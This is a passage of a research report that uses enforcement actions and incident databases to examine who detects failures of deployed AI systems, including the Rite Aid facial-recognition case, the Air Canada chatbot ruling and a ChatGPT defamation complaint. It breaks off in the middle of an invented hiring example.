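# Who Catches AI Failures: Evidence from Enforcement Actions against Deployed Systems

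## What an enforcement action is and how to tell who noticed the failure

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence to spot shoplifters, screen job applicants, look for benefit fraud and answer questions from the public. Some of these systems have misidentified people, treated groups unequally, misused personal data or fallen short of what their sellers promised. An enforcement action is a formal step that a regulator, prosecutor or court takes against a company or public body in response to such a failure: a complaint, order, fine, settlement or judgment. Private lawsuits are similar, although no public authority brings them.

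Enforcement actions are a good source on what went wrong because they produce documents with dates, error counts and internal messages. They are less useful for learning who noticed the failure, because an authority can usually establish that a company broke a rule without explaining who first saw the problem. Readers therefore have to infer this from the available evidence.

### Who can act, and what they have to prove

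The main consumer protection agency in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which applies two tests (FTC, 2025). A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably on a point that matters. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. For advertising claims, the question is often substantiation, the evidence a company must have before it makes a factual claim about its product. To file a case, the FTC needs "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred, not proof. Most companies can then accept a consent order, a binding settlement in which they take on duties, usually without admitting the allegations.

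European countries have data protection authorities, which are public bodies that enforce privacy law. Italy's is called the Garante. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an authority has to show that a company breached a duty when it handled personal data, for instance by doing so without a legal basis or without telling people. The authority doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, and the company must be able to demonstrate that it complied.

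Civil rights agencies, such as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for jobs, have to show discrimination. They can show that the company meant to treat a group worse, or that a rule that looks neutral unlawfully disadvantages a protected group, which is called disparate impact. Showing disparate impact requires comparing outcomes across groups, which a rejected applicant cannot do from a single rejection letter. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, so in the US they are now left mainly to states and private plaintiffs.

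State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, mostly rely on state consumer protection laws with legal tests similar to the FTC's, and on any state laws on biometrics, children or health.

Private plaintiffs have the hardest time starting a case. They must show that they were injured themselves, that the defendant caused the injury and that some law lets them sue over it (the FTC Act does not). They must also persuade a court that their account is more likely true than not. Before accusing a company, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels documents, testimony and written answers. A plaintiff generally has to sue first and wait for discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence.

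### Four events that people run together

"The regulator caught it" can refer to any of four events: somebody notices the failure, somebody reports it to an authority or publishes it, an authority opens a file, or somebody proves the failure in court or in a formal finding. These events can be years apart, and in some cases the failure is never proved.

The first detector is the person or body that first had evidence of the failure and recognised it as a failure, whether or not they acted. The detection route is how the failure came to light, whether through affected people, journalists, outside researchers, regulators, or people or tests inside the company. Detection lag is the time from the start of the failure to its first detection, and enforcement lag is the time from first detection to official action. A long detection lag means nobody could see the problem, or nobody looked. A long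 enforcement lag means somebody knew but the information did not reach the authority, or the authority was slow to act on it. The two lags have different remedies, so it matters which one a case had.

### Rite Aid: the failure

The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its stores from October 2012 to July 2020, according to Fortune (2023). On 19 December 2023, the FTC (2023) filed a complaint against the company in federal court in Pennsylvania and announced a settlement.

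According to the FTC, security staff "enrolled" photographs of people they suspected of theft or other wrongdoing in a database of at least tens of thousands of people. Many of the photographs were blurry stills or phone pictures. Software compared the faces of customers captured by store cameras with the database and computed a confidence score for each comparison. If a score was above a set threshold, the software sent an alert to employees' phones, generally without the score. For most enrolled people, the attached instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

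According to the FTC, employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020 alone. One enrolled image set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another image in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. The FTC says that image accounted for nearly 5 percent of all alerts in the period, which implies more than 20,000 alerts in about two months.

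Nobody knows how many of those alerts were wrong. Rite Aid's first system could not record how an alert turned out. Its second let staff mark an alert as a "Bad Match", but the company did not enforce the requirement to record outcomes, and staff recorded none for about two thirds of alerts. Nobody tracked a false-positive rate, so the thousands of recorded errors are a minimum.

These are all allegations. When it settled, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition claims, and CBS News' *Rite Aid "covert surveillance program" falsely ID'd customers as shoplifters, FTC says* reports that the company described a pilot in a limited number of stores. But the denial is general, and the FTC is not the only source for the false matches. Jeffrey Dastin had reported them for Reuters on 28 July 2020, in *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores*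 (2020), where he counted 200 stores. A blog copy of the article survives as Awesome Capital's *Rite Aid put facial recognition systems in hundreds of US stores* (2020).

### Who noticed first?

There are three candidates: the shoppers, the staff and the reporters.

A wrongly accused shopper knows at once that the accusation is wrong, but may not know that software prompted it. In September 2016, a manager in Los Angeles ordered Tristan Jackson-Stankunas out of a Rite Aid because of a photograph from another store. Jackson-Stankunas told Reuters that he and the man in the picture had nothing in common except that both were Black. Reuters could not confirm that facial recognition software was behind the accusation, though the store had the system by then. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not tell customers about the technology and instructed employees not to reveal it to them or to the media.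 Rite Aid told Reuters that it had put up signs, but reporters found none in more than a third of the stores where they saw the cameras. Several customers complained to Rite Aid of racial profiling, which was a reasonable reading of what had happened to them, but it attributed the problem to the employee rather than the database. In 2023, two readers commented on the FTC's blog post about the case that Rite Aid had falsely accused them, and one reported spending two years in court before the charges were dropped, but neither mentioned an alert from the system.

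The settlement partly addresses this. According to the FTC's summary, if Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must notify people when it enrols them or acts against them because of a match, and it must answer their complaints in writing.

Employees were much better placed to notice bad matches. An alert generally showed the enrolled photograph and the live image together, so they could spot a mismatch at a glance, without expertise. Current and former security agents and managers told Reuters that serious drawbacks emerged from 2013, and one person familiar with the system recalled poor photographs setting off 500 hits across the country in an hour. All ten current and former agents whom Reuters asked about that first system said it regularly misidentified people. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid "quickly became aware" of false matches, that an executive told the vendor about one enrolment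 causing "dozens of false alerts", and that the company held an internal investigation after an alert matched a Black woman to a picture of "a white lady with blonde hair". In that case, employees had called the police before they realised the mistake.

Dastin and colleagues at Reuters were the last to learn of the false matches, which they heard about from the staff. They visited 75 stores between October 2019 and July 2020, interviewed more than 40 people and drew on thousands of pages of internal documents. They themselves discovered that, among the stores they visited, those in poorer areas were nearly three times as likely to have the cameras.

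That leaves the staff, from 2013. The date comes from recollections some years later, most of them anonymous, and the FTC attaches no date to "quickly". It is still the best evidence available. The choice of candidate makes a great deal of difference to the lags, counting from October 2012 to the complaint of December 2023:

| Candidate | Earliest known date | Detection lag | Enforcement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
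| Store staff | 2013 | 3 to 14 months | 10 to 11 years |
| A shopper (Jackson-Stankunas) | September 2016 | about 4 years | about 7 years |
| Reuters, at publication | July 2020 | almost 8 years | almost 3½ years |

Staff knew about the failure almost from the beginning, but the information went no further. If we date the discovery from the Reuters article instead, the failure seems to have been hidden for most of a decade before the FTC took a few years to act on it.

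### From the first report to the settlement

Jackson-Stankunas made the first known report to an authority a week after the incident, long before the article, when he complained to the California Department of Consumer Affairs. The department replied that the matter was outside its jurisdiction and directed him to another state office. He wrote a bad review on Yelp instead.

The prospect of publication brought a faster response. Reuters had been in contact with Rite Aid since February 2020 and sent the company its findings in July. Within days, Rite Aid said it had stopped using the software, citing in part "a larger industry conversation". The FTC alleges that Rite Aid stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent. An earlier internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme had listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

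Rite Aid said in a statement reported by CBS News that the FTC's investigation began after the company had switched the system off, so no earlier than late July 2020. The FTC's case page lists the file number as 2023190. FTC file numbers normally begin with the fiscal year in which staff opened the matter, and fiscal 2020 ended on 30 September 2020. If Rite Aid's statement is accurate and the file number follows this convention, the FTC opened the file within about ten weeks after the shutdown.

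The Reuters article probably prompted the investigation, but the FTC did not state the trigger in the complaint, the press release or the case page. This is normal, because investigations are generally non-public and the FTC's policy is not to name complainants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2024), an investigation can begin with a request from the President, Congress or another agency, a referral from a court, a complaint from the public, or the FTC's own initiative. The FTC Practice and Procedure Manual's *Anticompetitive Conduct, Consumer Protection Matters, and Other Commission Activities* gives press monitoring as one example of own initiative. Rite Aid had also been under an FTC data security order since 2010, with outside assessments every two years, and the 2023 complaint covers violations of that order as well. A letter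 from a member of Congress, a shopper's complaint or a follow-up on the old order would fit the dates about as well as the Reuters article.

Judge Kelley Hodge entered the agreed order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, and no court tested the allegations at trial.

### The rule for naming a first detector

The rule for every case below starts from the failure as the authority or plaintiff defined it, because a different definition can change who noticed the failure. Rite Aid's staff, for example, noticed false matches. But the FTC also alleges that alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores. Noticing that pattern requires analyzing alerts across many stores, which the FTC says Rite Aid never attempted.

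The first detector is the earliest person or body shown by evidence to have had the information and understood that something was wrong. This excludes error logs that nobody read but includes an affected person who knew that a decision about them was wrong, even if they didn't know that software had produced it. Dated documents take precedence over later recollections, and a detection supported only by a complaint remains an allegation. This report separately mentions whoever reported the failure to the public or an authority, since that is often someone else.

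This report records four dates for each case, where they exist: when the system was deployed, when someone first noticed the failure, when the first publication or complaint appeared, and when the authority acted. For Rite Aid, these are October 2012, 2013, September 2016 and 19 December 2023. The report omits the date the authority opened its file because authorities rarely disclose it.

When there is no evidence of who noticed a failure first, this report lists the first detector as "unknown" and uses the earliest dated sign that anyone knew to calculate both lags. Someone may have noticed sooner, so the report marks the detection lag "at most" and the enforcement lag "at least". The trigger for an authority's action is also "unknown" unless someone with knowledge of the file identifies it. If a newspaper published a story in July and a regulator opened a file in September, the dates alone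 don't show that the story prompted the regulator.

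## What incident counts say about who detects failures, and what they miss

Rite Aid's staff saw the false matches years before anyone outside the company wrote about them. One case can't show whether that is usual, but several research groups have counted who detected hundreds of AI failures. They found that companies that build or run AI systems detected roughly one public incident in twenty, and outsiders detected nearly all the rest. The companies' share could be this low even if they caught most of their own failures, because the counts leave out failures that companies kept quiet.

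### Where the incidents come from

Incident counts come from public databases of reported AI failures, compiled mostly from news coverage. The main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), and a monitor that the OECD builds from news reports.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines how the AIID collects incidents. Anyone can submit an article through a web form, and editors review it. By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, almost all in English. Most submitters had sent in one report, but a handful had sent in hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stop searching for articles about an incident when new ones add nothing interesting or when they run out of time. Seven incidents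 concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and the researchers suspect that this partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to enter.

A failure is therefore counted only if somebody makes it public in a way that reporters pick up, and a submitter then comes across the article and thinks it worth entering. Richards and colleagues conclude that data of this kind usually reflects reporting behaviour more than how often failures occur.

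The AIID contains few accounts from the companies themselves. Since 2023 its editors have tried to tag official responses from developers and deployers. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but 97 percent did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Most were reactions from other people, or statements that a journalist or regulator had extracted. Readers usually have to rely on news reports to learn whether a company had already noticed its failure.

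### The counts

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) provides the most direct count of who detects failures. The paper narrows 1,365 AIID records to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of systems already in use, excluding deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes. Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480, or 5 percent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

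"Internal monitoring" doesn't include every failure noticed by someone inside the company. If a security guard tells a newspaper about bad matches, an insider noticed the failure but no monitoring system did, and someone classifying the incident from the article would probably credit the journalist. The 5 percent covers only companies whose own checks caught a failure and whose success became public.

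Mumtaz and colleagues call a different result their most consequential finding. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market. The researchers used automated text analysis to look for signs of such monitoring in each incident, whether or not the Act applied to it. They classed 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant, against 5.3 percent of the others. They recommend that organisations adopt continuous monitoring first.

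Much of that gap comes from how they measured it. Their coding scheme assesses Article 72 using keywords about monitoring and the detection method, so detection by internal monitoring already counts as evidence of monitoring. The comparison therefore comes close to testing whether companies that caught a failure by monitoring were monitoring. Oddly, 3 of the 24 still did not pass. A significance test (p < 0.001) rules out chance as the explanation, but it doesn't correct for this overlap between the measures.

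Their second comparison is less exposed to this problem. It uses a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also covers recalls, disclosure and accountability. Of the internally detected incidents, 95.8 percent showed high or moderate alignment with the framework, against 58.1 percent of the rest. That is a ratio of about 1.6, compared with about 17 for Article 72. The researchers point out that companies that monitor may simply be better run, so even this smaller gap doesn't show that monitoring causes better conduct. They also left checking the automated coding against expert judgement to future work. These limitations don't affect the count of 24 internally detected incidents, which is the number that matters for detection.

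*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers coded the reports independently and settled their disagreements. They recorded who first revealed each incident to the public. Victims and members of the public made up the largest group. Developers and the organisations that had adopted the systems each revealed less than 5 percent of the incidents. Whistleblowers and white-hat hackers, who look for security holes to report them, revealed five between them, and 14 incidents had no recorded source.

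The person who tells the public about a failure may not be the one who first noticed it. For Rite Aid's false matches, this method would record Reuters or its sources in 2020 and leave out the seven years in which staff already knew. The mix of cases also differs from the other sample. The most common type among the 202 incidents was fabricated content, such as fake images and impersonation, which often involves a stranger misusing a tool, with no error for a deployer's monitoring to find. Mumtaz and colleagues had removed most such cases. Although the samples differ, their similar results of around 5 percent are weak confirmation, because both databases draw on the news and tend to miss failures that never reach it.

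The figure is even lower for disclosure to investors, measured in a much larger dataset. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three databases and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. For 1,901 of them, a company involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the incident. Companies had reported 33 of those incidents, or 1.7 percent, in their filings. They must disclose to the SEC only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a false accusation against a shopper rarely meets that standard. A company could also have told its customers or a safety regulator without telling its investors.

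| Study | Incidents | What the researchers counted | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz and colleagues | 480 | Internal monitoring detected the failure | 5% |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | 202 | Developer or adopter first told the public | Under 5% each |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 | Company reported the incident to the SEC | 1.7% |

### What reaches the courts

Court records are selected differently from incident reports, so they offer a partial check on the databases. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) searched US federal court opinions for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", kept 559 in which AI was central to the dispute, and compared the types of dispute with the types of harm in the AIID.

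The incident database and the court opinions contain very different mixes of problems. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups make up 147 incidents, or 14.9 percent of the database, but only 4.7 percent of the opinions. The paper uses two different totals for its percentages, and both include opinions about people who used AI to write their court filings (217 by one of its counts). Without those, discrimination accounts for 22 of 342 opinions, or 6.4 percent, which is still less than half its share of the database. Intellectual property is far more common in court, with 135 opinions compared with two incidents in the nearest database category. The 261 incidents filed under safety, failures and limitations have no clear counterpart in the opinions.

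The law explains much of this. A harm has to fit an existing statute or doctrine, the plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, and a clause in the terms of service may send the dispute to private arbitration. Federal law also protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court held that this protection barred claims about Facebook's recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, so it never examined whether the algorithm had done any harm. Yu and colleagues conclude that outcomes depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing law recognises.

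Neither list can be used to measure what the other misses. The search would have missed opinions that use only the term "algorithm" or "automated decision system", and a case that settles early may never produce an opinion. The opinions are also all American, while the incident list includes other countries. The plaintiffs were individuals in 150 of the 342 opinions, companies in 138 and government bodies in 21, but a plaintiff may have learned of the failure from a newspaper or a lawyer. Counts of agency actions also change with an agency's priorities, even when the number of failures stays the same.

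### How economists counted the detectors of fraud

Researchers on corporate fraud ran into the same difficulty earlier and handled it with more care. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They circulated a version in 2007 and revised it before publication. The shares moved a little between versions:

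| Who revealed the fraud | 2007 version | 2009 manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| News media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| SEC | 6% | 7% |

The 2007 sample had 230 cases. By 2009 the economists had cut it to 216, dropping 14 in which they judged that the company could not have known its optimistic statements would prove wrong. Differences of a few points between detectors therefore don't deserve much weight. The broad result still held, with no single group dominating and the people who had a formal duty to look doing poorly. According to NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary from the research organisation that issued the early version, official watchdogs revealed only a little over 35 percent of the frauds, even on a generous definition that includes auditors and industry regulators.

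Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) describe their method in detail, and it is a good model for anyone counting AI failures. For each case, the team collected about 800 news articles and looked for whoever had started the revelation. A research assistant and at least one of the economists coded the case independently. A year later, the economists recoded every case without looking at the earlier result. They also put their evidence into a 70-page document and asked colleagues to correct it. Finally, they checked share prices, which fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the date they had picked.

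Their rule for the media is the part most worth copying. A newspaper got credit only if its reporters had dug up the story themselves. If the article credited a source, even an anonymous employee, the source got the credit. Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive celebrated in the press as the whistleblower, did not count as the detector because the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had already begun to expose the fraud. Under this rule, employees would probably get credit for detecting the false matches at Rite Aid, since Reuters attributed them to current and former security staff. Reuters would get credit for finding that cameras were concentrated in poorer areas. The rule cannot account for undisclosed tips, which Dyck and colleagues acknowledge make the employees' share too low.

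They explain the pattern mainly by access to information and by rewards. Employees come across evidence in their normal work, while the SEC or a law firm has to search for it. But among employees whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed after coming forward. In health care, where many frauds are committed against government programmes, an employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41 percent of frauds in that industry and 14 percent in all others.

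Dyck and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not see frauds that nobody caught or frauds caught so early that they never became public. A board that quietly stops a fraud in its first month leaves no lawsuit or news article. The 17 percent for employees is therefore a share of the frauds that became scandals, and it may not reflect how often employees detect fraud overall.

### The selection effect

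A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases we can see are not a fair sample of all cases. For detection routes it has a simple form. Suppose that route k is the first to catch a share dₖ of all failures, and that a fraction qₖ of those become public. The route's share of the public record is then

sₖ = dₖqₖ / Σⱼ dⱼqⱼ

where the sum runs over all routes. Failures that nobody catches have no place in the formula, just as they have none in the databases.

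Incident counts can greatly understate the share of failures that insiders catch. Suppose insiders catch 900 of 1,000 detected failures and outsiders catch the other 100. Insiders fix theirs without announcing them, and only 5 become public. The outsiders are journalists, campaigners and angry customers, so 95 of the failures they catch become public. Insiders then account for 5 percent of the 100 recorded incidents, although they caught 90 percent of the failures.

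Starting from the 5 percent that Mumtaz and colleagues counted, it is possible to work backwards. With only two routes, inside and outside, the odds in the record equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two publicity rates. Each possible truth then requires a particular ratio:

| Insiders' true share of detections | How much more often an outside detection must become public |
|---|---|
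| 5% | Equally often |
| 25% | About 6 times |
| 50% | 19 times |
| 75% | 57 times |
| 90% | 171 times |

None of these rows is absurd. Outsiders who find a failure often want attention for it, and journalists will almost always publish what they find. Companies have legal and commercial reasons to stay silent about the failures they find. If 90% of journalists' findings and 5% of companies' findings become public, the ratio is 18, and insiders would be catching nearly half of all failures.

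The 1.7 percent from the SEC filings can't serve as an estimate of the companies' publicity rate, because the 1,901 incidents behind it were already public. The rate in the formula is a share of all the failures that companies knew about, including those they hid. At Rite Aid, these failures would include the thousands of false matches that employees allegedly recorded before the Reuters article appeared.

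The same distortion affects the ranking of outside routes. Reporters publicize nearly all the failures they discover, whereas very few of the failures shoppers discover become public. Tristan Jackson-Stankunas's complaint about Rite Aid is known because Reuters interviewed him, and nobody can say how many other shoppers complained but never met a reporter. Journalists may outnumber affected people in a count only because journalists can publish what they find.

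Publicity also depends on the size of the failure. When the fraud researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements it led to, the media's share rose from 13 to 24 percent, because reporters were more prominent in the big cases. News-based databases lean towards big cases too. No incident database records failures that companies catch before release.

### Estimating the cases nobody caught

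Capture-recapture is one method for estimating what a record leaves out. It comes from biology, where researchers mark the animals they trap, release them, and count how many turn up again in a second round of trapping.

Suppose two teams search independently for failures of a certain kind. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 30 percent of the first team's failures. If it has also found 30 percent of all failures, the total is about 100 (40 × 30 / 12). Together the teams have found 58 different failures, which leaves about 42 that neither has found.

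The calculation depends on the searches being independent. If the second team reads the first team's list, or both read the same newspaper, they will find more of the same cases and the estimate will be too low. For example, if the overlap rose from 12 to 20, the estimate would drop to 60, and the teams, having found 50 different failures, would believe that only 10 were missing. Famous cases also lower the estimate, even when the teams never communicate, because everybody finds them. If the teams instead divide the work and avoid each other's cases, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

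The AI databases are poorly suited to this method. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* notes that the AIAAIC repository already contains most of the incidents in the other two collections. With so much overlap, the formula would suggest that few incidents are missing. But all three collections depend on news coverage, so a failure that no journalist covered has almost no chance of entering any of them. The method would therefore estimate only how many incidents had made the news. To learn more, researchers would need lists drawn from different sources, such as press reports and a regulator's complaint files, and a reliable way to tell when two entries describe the same failure.

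Dyck, Morse and Zingales later took another approach to studying fraud, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Andersen was one of the big American accounting firms and audited Enron. When Enron's fraud came out in late 2001, Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of all large listed US companies, came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the books closely, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking for the next scandal.

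*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares former Andersen clients, which came under heavy scrutiny, with the clients of other auditors. It counts only frauds that began before the scrutiny did. Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, p the chance of detection in normal times and s the chance under heavy scrutiny. The share of companies caught is then f × p among other auditors' clients and f × s among former Andersen clients. Dividing the first share by the second cancels the unknown f and leaves p/s. Even heavy scrutiny misses some frauds, so s is below 1 and p/s is higher than p. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the share of frauds that normally come to light.

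Their best estimate of the ratio is 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which would mean that at least two thirds of frauds normally stay hidden. The estimate varies by measure, from 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed to 0.52 for SEC enforcement releases. As in the earlier study, nearly all the cases were settled, so these are alleged frauds.

The argument holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies beforehand. If they were more dishonest, the ratio would be too low and the estimate of hidden fraud too high. Dyck and colleagues point to earlier research that found no difference in the quality of Andersen's audits, and they also made their own comparison of the two groups of companies. The Enron scandal may also have made people look harder at every company, which would raise detection in the comparison group and make ordinary detection look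 better than it was.

The one-third figure does not carry over to AI. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and their shareholders lose money when a fraud comes out, which attracts lawyers. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening tool has no accounts to read and may never learn that the tool exists. Researchers could still use the study's design, however. If a scandal exposed one vendor of hiring software, they could compare its customers with those of rival vendors and see how many older failures came to light in each group.

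A company can find its own missed errors much more easily by checking a random sample. Rite Aid could have got a rough false-match rate within days by comparing the photographs in a few hundred randomly chosen alerts. No outsider could have done this, because the alerts were on Rite Aid's systems.

### Questions the record can still answer

One well-documented public incident is enough to show that a detection route can work. The five disclosures by whistleblowers and white-hat hackers show that such people sometimes expose AI failures, but five out of 202 doesn't indicate how often they notice one. Likewise, the 24 internally detected incidents are only a minimum count of failures detected that way.

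Incident records are more reliable on what happens after a failure becomes public, because the public cases are then the whole population of interest. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to code 1,060 AIAAIC incidents, after checking its answers against human coders. The company or other party responsible had communicated about the harm in 51 percent of the incidents. Some form of remedy followed in 15 percent, compensation in 6 percent, and the end of a product or feature in 4 percent. The count would miss private settlements and quiet fixes, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

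Timing is harder to determine. Where the files give both dates, Allmendinger and colleagues found a median of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date under which a database lists the incident. The middle half of cases fell between 5 and 485 days. The median excludes failures that are still hidden, so the typical lag over all failures must be longer. In well-documented individual cases, researchers can still work out both the detection lag and the enforcement lag, and these are more useful than the median.

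Comparisons within the record can be valid if the publicity filter is the same on both sides. Auditors' share of revealed frauds rose from 6 to 24 percent after a tougher auditing standard took effect in late 2002, and a change in publicity alone seems unlikely to explain that rise. The health care result is harder to interpret, because a reward for suing gives employees a reason to look and speak up but also turns what they know into a public lawsuit. Some of the difference between 41 and 14 percent may come from employees who would have noticed just as much in another industry but said nothing.

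Counts of public incidents cannot establish which route catches the most AI failures or what share of failures nobody catches. A rise in the count is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect more failures, more reporters covering the subject or a more diligent editor. Unlike the totals, individual cases can show what a particular person was able to see and why it was enough for them to recognize that something had gone wrong.

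## Applicants, tenants, customers and suspects who noticed errors about themselves

People can catch an AI system's error about themselves if they know the truth and can see what the system produced. Tristan Jackson-Stankunas, the shopper ordered out of a Rite Aid over a photograph of another man, knew the truth but could not see what the system had produced. Discrimination is even harder to spot because it is a difference in how a system treats groups of people.

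### Errors that one person could see

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) brought a case against iTutorGroup that involved hardly any AI. The company sold online English lessons to students in China and hired tutors in the United States through an online form. In early 2020, Wendy Pincus applied with her real date of birth, and the company immediately rejected her. About a day later, she reapplied with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview, according to HR Dive's report on the EEOC's complaint.

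Pincus's two applications were identical except for her stated age, so age was almost the only possible explanation for the different results. The EEOC (2022) alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Software applies a fixed rule like that the same way every time, so changing one answer flips the result. A model that learns its criteria from past data might give age only a small weight or infer it from a graduation year. Pincus's second application might then have failed too, and she would have learned nothing from it.

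Her experiment exposed one rejection, but the EEOC already alleged more than 200 when it sued on 5 May 2022, so that figure presumably came from its own investigation of her complaint. According to Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a case summary with the court docket, the parties settled before the phase of discovery in which they planned to examine the rejected applications. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and argued that its tutors were contractors, whom the age discrimination law doesn't cover. It paid $365,000 under a consent decree that Judge Pamela Chen signed on 8 September 2023.

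The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) bars the company from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer. This makes the alleged rule impossible to apply and also removes the form field that Pincus used to expose it.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. Moffatt later learned from Air Canada employees that the airline's actual policy excluded claims after travel. By then Moffatt had spent C$1,630.36 on two flights and had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Moffatt emailed the screenshot to Air Canada on 5 February 2023. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said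 the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

The admission did not lead to a refund, so Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered it to pay C$812.02. Air Canada had pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. One click would have revealed the error on the first day, but a customer who trusted the answer had no reason to look. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and nobody established how many other customers had received the same answer.

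Robert Williams recognised the error as soon as detectives showed him a picture. Detroit police arrested him outside his home in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. At the police station, Williams held the still next to his face and said it was not him. By his account, a detective said the computer must have got it wrong.

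Williams learned from that remark that software was involved. Without it, he would have known that the police had the wrong man, but he would have had no more reason than Jackson-Stankunas to suspect a face match. He spent about 30 hours in custody. *The New York Times* published his story in June 2020, and he sued the city in April 2021. In the settlement of June 2024, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which officers had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants, which can identify people who were never told about a face match.

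In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the false claims more believable to anyone who knew a little about him. On 20 March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, alleging that OpenAI had breached its duty under EU law to keep personal data accurate.

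Holmen found the error only because he typed his own name into ChatGPT. An employer or neighbour could have asked the same question months earlier and said nothing to him. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search and the chatbot no longer repeated the story, so only a saved copy could show what Holmen had read. Saved conversations are even more important in the lawsuits that families have brought over consumer chatbots.

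### When a rejected person can only suspect

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score that is supposed to predict whether an applicant will be a good tenant. In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts, and the management company turned her down because of her score. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the management company replied that it could not override the result.

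Louis had decent evidence that the score was wrong about her, but her rent payments could not prove her legal claim that it unlawfully disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers. She and the other plaintiffs alleged in *Louis v. SafeRent*, a private lawsuit from May 2022, that the score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, which typically covers most of the rent. SafeRent denied wrongdoing. In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, under which the company also stopped scoring applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation validated the score. No court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

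An invented example shows what a plaintiff in such a case needs. Suppose that a hiring tool screens 4,000 people, half of them from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Passed | 600 (30%) | 420 (21%) |

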